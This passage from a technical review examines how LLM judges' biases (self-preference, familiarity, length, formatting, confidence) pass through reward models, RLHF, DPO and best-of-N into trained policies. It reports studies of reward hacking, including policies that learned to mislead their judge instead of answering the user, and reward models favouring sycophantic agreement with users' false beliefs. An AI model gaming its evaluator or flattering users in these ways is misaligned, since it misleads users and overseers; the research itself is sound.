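Another way to avoid the confound is to use tasks with a known result. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve judges decide whether answers met each criterion, one at a time. On IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a program had already determined which criteria each answer failed. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the reference was a majority vote of five judges.

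Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures, then divided that rate by the rate for unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the ratios for six of the judges.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
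| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only those for Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were clearly above it. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 accepted 38% of its own failures and about 2% of other models' failures. Part of this gap exists because strong models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch. But on the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude's (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8).

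GPT-5 could be this lenient towards its own code without preferring it, because if it misread a problem when writing the program, it may misread the problem again when judging. Misreadings that both models share could also explain why gpt-oss-120b was even more lenient towards GPT-5's code than towards its own, with a ratio of 8.95.

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues also compared each judge's answers with only those of unrelated models of similar quality. GPT-5 still showed self-preference, though its ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38. Qwen3 235B no longer did, as its ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95. Self-preference varies too much between judges and tasks to summarize with a single figure.

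Self-preference also depends on the format of the judgment. In a test of open models on IFEval, it was much stronger when the judges compared two answers than when they assessed each answer alone.

### Related models

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges prefer answers from their own model family, without showing any judge its own answers. The judges came from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, each judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts.

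Answer quality confounded the results here as well. When the researchers compared how much each judge supported its own family with how much it supported the others, Qwen seemed to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but Qwen also had the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The researchers then kept the answers fixed and compared the judges, for example by checking whether Qwen's answers did better with the Qwen judge than with the other three. By this measure, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points, Llama had 3.4 and Gemma had 8.4.

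Across all four families, an answer received 55.1% of the support from a related judge and 48.3% from an unrelated one. Adding human verdicts on 248 of the pairs to the statistical model didn't reduce the effect. But the two annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs they labelled, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

The true preference may be stronger, because the judges changed their verdict with the order of the answers in 55.4% of cases, and the researchers counted each of these as a tie. Among the consistent verdicts, the gap was 21.1 points, but those verdicts came disproportionately from certain judges and probably from easier pairs.

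### How much familiarity explains

Awuni and colleagues also recorded how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the rest, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the effect of family on the log-odds fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%.

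Most of the family preference therefore correlates with familiarity. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes it, because a judge may both predict certain answers more easily and rate them higher for some other reason, such as a shared standard for what a good explanation contains. To test whether familiarity is the cause, researchers would have to vary how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

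Pombal and colleagues reached a different conclusion. For nine open judges, they looked only at the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, where familiarity should be roughly equal. The self-preference ratio in this group was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, so they argued that familiarity can't be the whole explanation. But on IFEval the ratio was 0.94, which suggests no self-preference.

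This control is also fairly weak, because nearly all of a judge's own answers fell in the lowest quarter and may well have been the most predictable answers within it. *Who Judges Matters* used the exact difference in log-probability, a finer control, but it covered open-ended questions rather than code. The two results are compatible if familiarity matters more when there is no right answer to check.

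Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain the preference for English answers either. In comparisons between answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and the judge's preference. The judge still tended to prefer the English answer when the difference in perplexity was held constant.

### Choices without a writing style, and labels

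*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having models choose story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 elements, and repeated the task 30 times. Their selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, without being told which model had made each one.

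Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a model that accounted for how good each model's selections were and how severe each judge was. This left an average self-preference of 0.18 points, which fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

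This result does not necessarily contradict the rubric study, because the two experiments test different things. Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges overlook faults in their own text, while Chae and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own choices when someone else wrote all the sentences. If self-preference comes from style or from repeating one's own errors, it should appear in the first experiment but not in the second.

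Chae and colleagues consider their result evidence against familiarity because a judge's own selections should seem familiar to it. But a judge that would have chosen the same sentences doesn't necessarily find them easier to predict word by word.

Individual judges can also have preferences even when the average is near zero. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, the average was not significant, but the judges differed by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points. Developers often train on labels from a single judge, so that judge's preference matters more to them than the average.

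Telling judges who wrote a selection had a clearer effect. Each judge scored 40 pairs, each containing one of its own selections and one by another model that it had previously rated about equally. Describing a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with describing it as another model's, and it made no difference whether the description was true. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections described as their own. In a second test with research proposals, the same change in description raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

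A judge may also guess that it wrote an answer. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges to identify their own work. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for code that it didn't. It's unclear whether recognition causes the preference, since a judge might be more likely to claim code that it thinks is correct.

### When the policy writes both answers

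The judge formula can include authorship and familiarity as separate terms:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta s + d\,\Delta u + f\,\Delta \ell)$$

Here $\Delta u$ is 1 if only answer A comes from the judge or its family, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. $\Delta\ell$ is the difference between the answers' average log-probability per token according to the judge, and $d$ and $f$ are the strengths of the two preferences. If the policy wrote both answers, $\Delta u$ is 0. A judge from the policy's family might rate both answers higher, but that doesn't affect which one it prefers. Author labels also have no effect if the prompt describes both authors the same way.

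A judge that tends to write "there is no doubt that" will probably find the longer, more assured of the two answers about why ice floats easier to predict. This familiarity may explain some of the preferences for tone and formatting in earlier experiments.

Style seems to account for part of the effect. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's DBG score fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points. Rewriting in an "attractive" style lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 18.7 to 7.2, although guessing may inflate both of Llama's scores.

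*Who Judges Matters* estimates that an advantage of one standard deviation in log-probability added 0.144 to the log-odds. As a rough guide, if two answers were otherwise tied, the more familiar one would win 53.6% of the time, for a lead of about 720 in 10,000 pairs. That is less than a third of the lead from the length preference in the earlier worked example, but far more than chance would produce. Two answers from one policy probably differ less in predictability than answers from two families, which would make the lead smaller. On the other hand, counting inconsistent verdicts as ties makes the estimate too low.

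The protection from $\Delta u = 0$ disappears when the two answers come from different models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. Any consistent difference between the two models' answers, such as length or formatting, then predicts the label, even without a biased judge and even if the chosen answer is better every time.

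A brief literature search found no experiment that measures familiarity bias between two answers from the same policy. It also found no evidence that a judge and a policy from the same family drift together over repeated rounds of training. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they left testing this to future work.

*Preference Leakage*, a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that Pombal and colleagues cite, found that a judge can favour models trained on text it generated. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations, and the two had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points when they judged each other's answers against their own. The standard chat versions, which had learned from different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Shared training data may bring two models' styles and preferences closer together. These studies are the closest evidence,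 but they are indirect because neither used a judge's labels to train a policy over several rounds.

Labels that favour familiar text could pull the policy towards the judge's style, round after round. But this drift might stop by itself, because once all of the policy's answers are about equally predictable to the judge, $\Delta\ell$ is close to zero and familiarity no longer decides the label. Researchers could test this by recording the judge's log-probabilities for both answers in every round and checking whether they predict its verdicts on pairs that people consider equally good.

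## How a lean in the labels reaches the trained model

A judge's preference affects the trained model only if each later step passes it on. The simplest case is a single training run with a fixed judge. The policy writes pairs of answers to questions like the one about ice, and the judge labels them. As in the earlier worked example, the judge picks the longer answer in 62% of ties, and a reward model that fits the labels scores that answer 0.5 higher. The policy then trains against that reward model and writes the longer version more often, because extra words raise the score.

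How much more often the policy produces what the labels favour depends on how strongly the last training step optimises the score. A slight preference in the labels can become a very strong one in the policy.

### Amplification by reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, Shapira and colleagues use the exact solution in the ideal case, which can be written as

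$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. $Z(x)$ is the same for two answers to the same prompt and cancels in their odds, so training multiplies the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the longer answer's reward minus the shorter one's.

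Suppose the starting policy explains floating ice in 160 words 30% of the time and in 60 words the rest of the time. With an advantage of 0.5, the long version's share becomes:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% |

When $\beta$ is 1, the policy ends up with exactly the judge's preference. A policy that started with an even split would end up writing the longer answer 62% of the time. When $\beta$ is below 1, the policy's preference is stronger than the judge's. DPO has the same optimal solution, so the same factor applies. Real training runs often stop well short of that solution.

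The policy also has to produce the feature already. Shapira and colleagues show that the share of responses with a feature changes in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share before training. If a policy almost never uses bold text, there are few bold responses for the reward model to score highly.

Clear pairs can counteract the judge's preference on near-ties. With weak optimisation, the direction in which the model changes depends on the average log-odds of winning across pairs, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that nine in ten long answers each beat a short one 60% of the time, while the tenth contains an error and wins only 1% of the time. Long answers win 54% of the labels, but their average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about −0.09, so a reward model that fits every pair scores them slightly lower on average than short answers.

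However, this protection disappears under stronger optimisation. At $\beta = 1$, the average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 1.35 for long answers and 1 for short ones. The policy learns to avoid the few long answers with errors and to write long answers without errors more often.

### Amplification by best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged and uses only the order of the scores. If all the answers about ice are equally good, any long answer outscores any short one, whether its advantage is 0.01 or 0.5, so the selected answer is long unless all N are short. If 30% of the policy's answers are long, the chance of selecting a long one is $1 - 0.7^N$, which is 76% for four answers and over 99% for sixteen.

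Differences in quality weaken this effect. In the earlier worked example, one unit of quality added 2 to the score. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, choosing from sixteen answers raises the share of long ones from 30% to only about 40%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the share rises to about 97%. So the reward model selects mainly for quality when the answers differ a lot in quality, and mainly for length when they are nearly equal.

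Penalised reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the spread of quality in this way. If quality and length are unrelated among the starting policy's answers, and the reward adds the two, the shares in the table above stay the same however much quality varies.

### Adding biased pairs on purpose

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested this process by adding biased pairs to a dataset. They took 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 point and removed the answers that used the format under test. They then added pairs containing the same answer with and without bold text or a list, always labelling the formatted version as better. They trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs per format, again identical apart from the formatting.

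| Added pairs, as a share of the base data | Chose bold text | Chose a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

A 0.7% share, at most about 500 pairs, moved the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The two answers in each of these pairs have the same content, so the pairs are near-ties by construction. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn a surface feature from near-ties while it learns about quality from clear pairs.

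The reward model is less fragile than the small percentages suggest. The base data contained no lists, so the added pairs were the only evidence about lists, and all of them favoured the list. In ordinary data, some answers with lists lose, and a biased judge favours the formatted version only some of the time.

The win rates are also a poor measure of how strong the preference is. Because a reward model always gives the same answer the same score, one that added just 0.01 for a list would score the list higher in every pair that was otherwise identical. The win rates show how widely the reward model applied the preference, but a small difference in quality might still outweigh it.

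In their first test of policy training, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. All the resulting policies used more bold text and more lists than before, even the one whose reward model was trained without the added pairs. Adding bold pairs to the reward model's data further increased the policy's use of bold text. Because only the added pairs differed, this comparison is good evidence that a preference in the labels reached the policy.

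Best-of-N selection had a smaller effect. With the reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

In a second test, they started from a version of Llama 3 8B that used little formatting. The table also includes a policy that another team trained from the same model with an ordinary reward model. The last column is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

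| Policy | Bold text | Lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, reward model with added pairs | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO, reward model with added pairs | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO, other team's ordinary reward model | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

DPO had few examples of bold text to learn from. When 0.4% of answers contain bold text, at most about 2% of prompts will have a bold answer among five. Repeated rounds of DPO keep generating new answers, as does proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, so both can build on small increases in bold text.

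The other team's policy used even more lists, although its reward model's data had no added list pairs. The increase in lists therefore can't be due to the added pairs alone. It's also unclear whether any of these policies got worse. Their win rates rose, but the AlpacaEval judge, GPT-4, favours formatting too. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, the score rose from 76.9% to 79.4% with DPO and fell to 73.6% with PPO. The other team's PPO policy scored 74.1%, so biased labels are unlikely to explain the fall.

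### A later test with a single word

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a reward model can learn a preference that the judge doesn't have. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

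In 41.2% of the pairs, only the chosen answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. On new pairs with similar content, the resulting reward model preferred the answer with "AI" 76.9% of the time and scored it 0.61 higher on average. GPT-4.1 itself preferred the version without the word in 79.4% of such pairs. The reward model had learned to score the word higher because it appeared in better answers.

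Training magnified this preference. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100% with both PPO and DPO. Best-of-N selection raised it from 20% to 60% with sixteen candidates.

In a version of the experiment without the trigger phrase, the share of selected answers containing the word rose from 45.4% with one candidate to 81.6% with four and 97.2% with sixteen. This is close to what the best-of-N formula gives if answers with the word always win, which is 91% with four candidates and almost 100% with sixteen.

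Hahm and colleagues also used the biased labels to train two models whose use of the word "AI" had no connection with answer quality. In Qwen3-4B, the share of answers containing the word went up from 10.0% to 21.4%. In Llama 3.2 3B, it started at 11.0% and reached 15.0%. These increases are much smaller, and the second may be little more than chance. But they are a better guide to what biased labels do on their own, because the researchers hadn't trained these models to put the word in their best answers.

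They then mixed the biased pairs into ordinary data at shares of 3% and 5%, and the effect appeared only at 5%. That share is well above the 0.14% that changed the preference for lists, probably because this test measured which answers best-of-N selected rather than the scores of matched pairs.

Two further tests limit what this experiment implies about near-ties. When answers with and without the word "AI" were about equally good, best-of-N selection did not increase its use, so near-ties alone don't create a preference for a feature the judge doesn't already favour. Four outside reward models preferred answers without "AI" in matched pairs but still increased its use, because the answers containing it were better. A feature can therefore become more common during training even when neither the judge nor the reward model favours it.

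### What reward models learn from ordinary data

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked at preferences that reward models had picked up without anyone deliberately injecting them. It covered five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result without the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair.

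The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same public dataset, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. On average, the models preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. The rate was 89.5% for list structure and 60.1% for length. Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

The results differed considerably across the five features. The reward models chose answers with lists about as often as people did, so their preference for structure was hardly a bias by human standards. They disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. The three judges chose the answer that agreed with the user about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

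To find out where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The reward models also prefer both features, but the size of each imbalance doesn't predict how far the models depart from human judgment. Structure had the larger imbalance, yet the models disagreed with people least about it.

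The rise in preference for structured answers, from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the reward models' choices, doesn't have to mean that reward models exaggerate slight patterns in the data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude they do. A reward model that learned the 65.5% preference perfectly would score the structured answer about 0.64 higher, and would then choose it in 100% of otherwise identical pairs.

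The correlations are more convincing because consistent scoring can strengthen a correlation but can't change its sign. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so the reward model seems to favour some features that people slightly dislike. The study trained no policies, and it can't show that the imbalance caused the reward model's preference because it didn't vary the imbalance. The list experiment provides evidence of causation, but only for formatting.

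### Policies trained against a fixed judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed the whole process from labels to policy. They treated gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score straight away, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies with GRPO, and the gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

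Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Its score from the training judge kept rising, usually to the maximum of 9, while its score from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either, nor did giving the training judge a scoring guide written by the gold judge.

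With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Judged by the gold scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

But the most successful policy had learned to earn its high scores by writing text that misled the judge instead of doing what the user asked. Liu and colleagues saw this in all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected. The same policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with different prompts and GPT-4.1 as the judge. A high score from an independent AI judge therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking, because two judges can share a weakness.

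A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set didn't predict the results of training policies with it. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained on the gold judge's written reasoning scored 85.9, and policies trained with it earned high gold scores. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained without that reasoning scored 86.0, but policies trained with it showed the usual fall in gold scores. Training pushes a policy toward answers that the judge overrates, and such answers may be rare or absent in the test set.

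*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a reward model that had already received extra training against known exploits. Its accuracy on the test set was about the same as before that training. As the reward kept rising, scores on MindEval, an outside benchmark, rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new.

Neither experiment tests near-ties directly, but Liu and colleagues' scoring method suggests how near-ties could matter. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and their whole-number scores would often tie. The researchers therefore averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. Two answers that would both get an 8 might then receive 8.1 and 7.9, and GRPO scales up such differences when all eight scores are close. The researchers didn't check whether these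 small differences followed a surface feature, but if they did, the policy would learn from them.

### The objection that a tie costs nothing

One view is that a judge has to break ties somehow, and length is as good a rule as any other. On this view, choosing the longer of two equally good answers doesn't lower quality, even if the judge does it 10,000 times, and neither does a policy that writes the longer version whenever both versions would be equally good.

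The objection holds if the preference affects only ties and the feature itself is harmless. The first condition is hard to meet because a reward model scores each answer separately. An answer that gains 0.5 for its length keeps that bonus even when the alternative is better. In the worked example, that bonus is worth 0.25 units of quality.

Stored labels don't record how close each choice was. If longer answers always win ties and clearly better answers always win clear pairs, both kinds of label push the scores apart in the same way. A reward model could still learn a bonus for the favored feature that is too small to outweigh any real difference in quality, but only pairs in which the better answer lacks that feature teach it which matters more. Neither the pairs that Zhang and colleagues added nor the matched pairs in their test included such conflicts, so the experiment can't show whether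 the preference for lists would outweigh quality.

They give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred one answer to another, then reversed its verdict after the weaker one gained bold text or a list. Tripathi and colleagues found a similar effect, in which a confident tone outweighed broken formatting rules. These results show that judges' preferences affect more than ties, but neither involved training a model.

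The second condition fails when a feature is harmful in some answers and harmless in others. If two answers about ice are both correct, the more confident one does no harm. But a policy that learns to sound confident will also do so when it's wrong, and readers will have less reason to check.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added confidence ratings to answers from a reward-model benchmark, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two answers were identical, reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher rating, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had a high rating and the better one a low rating, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without ratings.

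They also tested policies before and after ordinary PPO training. Accuracy generally improved on six sets of questions, but the policies' stated confidence became a less reliable guide to whether they were right, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

Leng and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the reward models, but not to labels on near-ties. Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so the reward models probably extended a preference for something related, such as an assured tone, to high confidence ratings. Or they may have treated a high number as a score for the answer's quality. Either way, a preference can spread to answers unlike those in the labelled pairs.

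Reward models can do more direct harm by favoring replies that agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer, then generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The agreeing replies were wrong, so the reward models favored them despite a real difference in quality. The researchers didn't trace this preference back to particular labels.

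None of these studies follows near-ties alone from the judge's labels to worse answers. Zhang and colleagues come closest at the labeling stage, because the pairs they added differed only in formatting, but they chose the labels themselves and had no independent measure of harm. Liu and colleagues show a clear loss of quality in the answers but don't identify which labels caused it.

A direct test would use one judge and one set of prompts. One group of policies would train on all of the judge's labels, and another would train on the same data with coin flips replacing the judge's labels on near-ties. People would then compare the two groups' answers, including answers to questions the policies get wrong. If the first group's answers were longer or more confident but no more useful, the judge's choices on near-ties would be the cause. If the two groups' answers were equally good and differed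 only in style, the objection would be largely right.

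## Why answers grow longer over repeated training rounds

Many developers run preference training in several rounds. In each round, the current policy writes new pairs of answers, the judge labels them, and DPO uses the labelled pairs to train the policy for the next round. If the labels favour longer answers, the new policy writes longer answers, so the next round compares answers that are already long. These answers may also be closer in quality, because the policy now makes fewer mistakes.

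The reference model usually changes too. Each round penalises movement away from the previous round's policy, not from the original model. In the ideal case, with a reward $r$ that stays the same, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. So $k$ rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty $k$ times weaker. In the earlier example about floating ice, with $\beta = 1$, the share of long answers rises from 30% to 41% after one round and 98% after ten.

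Real policies can also learn to write answers longer than any they produced at the start. Suppose the lengths of a policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and each unit of length adds $b$ to the reward. If length and quality are unrelated, each round increases the average length by $b s^2/\beta$. With a standard deviation of 40 words, a reward of 0.5 per 100 words and $\beta = 0.1$, the average grows by 80 words per round.

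This formula doesn't include the spread of quality, so near-ties don't speed up the growth in length if the judge's preference is constant. They only explain why the extra words improve answers less and less.

### A model trained on its own answers

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, tested what happens when a policy's own answers replace those of other models. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers to UltraFeedback prompts. First they used the dataset's existing answers from various models, with GPT-4's labels. Then they replaced GPT-4 with PairRM, a model trained to rank answers. Finally, Mistral wrote the candidate answers, and PairRM picked the best and worst. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2.

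| Source of the answers | Ranker | Output length (characters) | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various models | GPT-4 | 1,664 | 16.5% | 20.4% |
| Various models | PairRM | 1,623 | 16.4% | 20.8% |
| Mistral | PairRM | 2,198 | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| Mistral, on newly generated prompts | PairRM | 2,130 | 28.2% | 26.0% |

Changing the ranker made little difference, but training on Mistral's own answers made the output 35% longer. The win rate rose by 8.8 points, or by 2.9 points after adjusting for length, so the policy probably improved, but by less than the unadjusted gain.

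Unlike PairRM, the other two judges the researchers used to rank Mistral's answers were prompted models, Mistral itself and the larger Mixtral. The researchers reported only win rates for these two judges. Win rates indicate length only roughly, because the ordinary win rate tends to exceed the length-adjusted one when answers are long. The ordinary rate was 1.5 points higher than the adjusted one with Mistral as the judge, 0.9 points lower with Mixtral, and 4.4 points lower for the policy trained on other models' answers with PairRM. Answers therefore probably grew with both prompted judges, but less with Mixtral.

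To find out why self-generated pairs had this effect, Shen, Wang and colleagues used sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to measure how similar the two answers in each pair were. The average similarity was 0.86 for Mistral's own pairs and 0.64 for the external ones. Mistral's own answers were also much more predictable to the model. Their average log-probability per token was −0.268 for the chosen answers and −0.271 for the rejected ones, a perplexity of about 1.3 for both. The external answers had perplexities of about 3.1 (chosen) and 6.9 (rejected).

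The researchers conclude that self-generated pairs are hard to rank accurately. This is likely true, but they didn't check PairRM's choices against human judgments, and similar answers aren't always close in quality. For example, two solutions to a math problem can share almost every sentence even though only one is correct.

The same measurements are hard to explain with the simple feedback loop. Dividing the answers' average total log-probability by their average log-probability per token gives a rough estimate of length. This is about 400 tokens for both the chosen and the rejected answers in Mistral's own pairs, and about 320 for the chosen and 240 for the rejected answers in the external pairs. PairRM may therefore have had almost no preference for length among Mistral's own answers, yet the policy trained on them wrote longer answers than the one trained on the external pairs. The external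 answers were shorter than Mistral's own, which may have kept the second policy's answers short. The comparison leaves out Mistral before training, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the first policy writing more and how much from the second being held back.

### Length inside the DPO loss

When two answers are nearly identical and both highly probable, the DPO loss still raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. Shen, Wang and colleagues suspect that this produces overly large updates and leads to longer, less informative answers. If so, answers could grow longer whatever the judge prefers. This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why answers would get longer rather than shorter.

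Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, offer a more specific account. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens. The margin inside the DPO loss is therefore

$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x)} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x)}\right],$$

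where the chosen answer has $T_w$ tokens and the rejected one $T_l$. (Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it.) If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, an answer of 200 tokens gains 2 and an answer of 80 tokens gains only 0.8. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long chosen answers, underestimates that of short ones, and learns more from the long ones.

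The researchers tested this by training a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model separately on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The chosen answer was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. The model averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks after training on the first set but 40.6 after training on the second, including a score of only 6.0 on IFEval. The researchers then changed the loss so that its sums for the chosen and rejected answers covered the same number of tokens, sampling tokens at random from the longer answer. The average for the second set rose to 49.7. The labels were the same, so the original loss must have contributed to the low average. However, this part of the study compared accuracy, not output length, and labels that always favour the shorter answer also teach the model to be brief regardless of quality.

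Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a different kind of length dependence. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ for one pair satisfies

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l}\right| = \frac{\pi_l}{\pi_w}.$$

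A longer answer usually has a lower probability, so the loss is more sensitive to it. One argument is that training mainly makes the longer answer more probable if it was chosen, and mainly suppresses it if it was rejected. Suppressing it doesn't teach the policy to write the shorter answer instead, so over many pairs the two effects would make the output longer.

This derivation has a gap. Training adjusts the network's parameters, and by the chain rule the effect of each parameter on $\pi_w$ is $\pi_w$ times its effect on $\log \pi_w$. The factor in the ratio cancels, leaving

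$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_w} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_l} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big).$$

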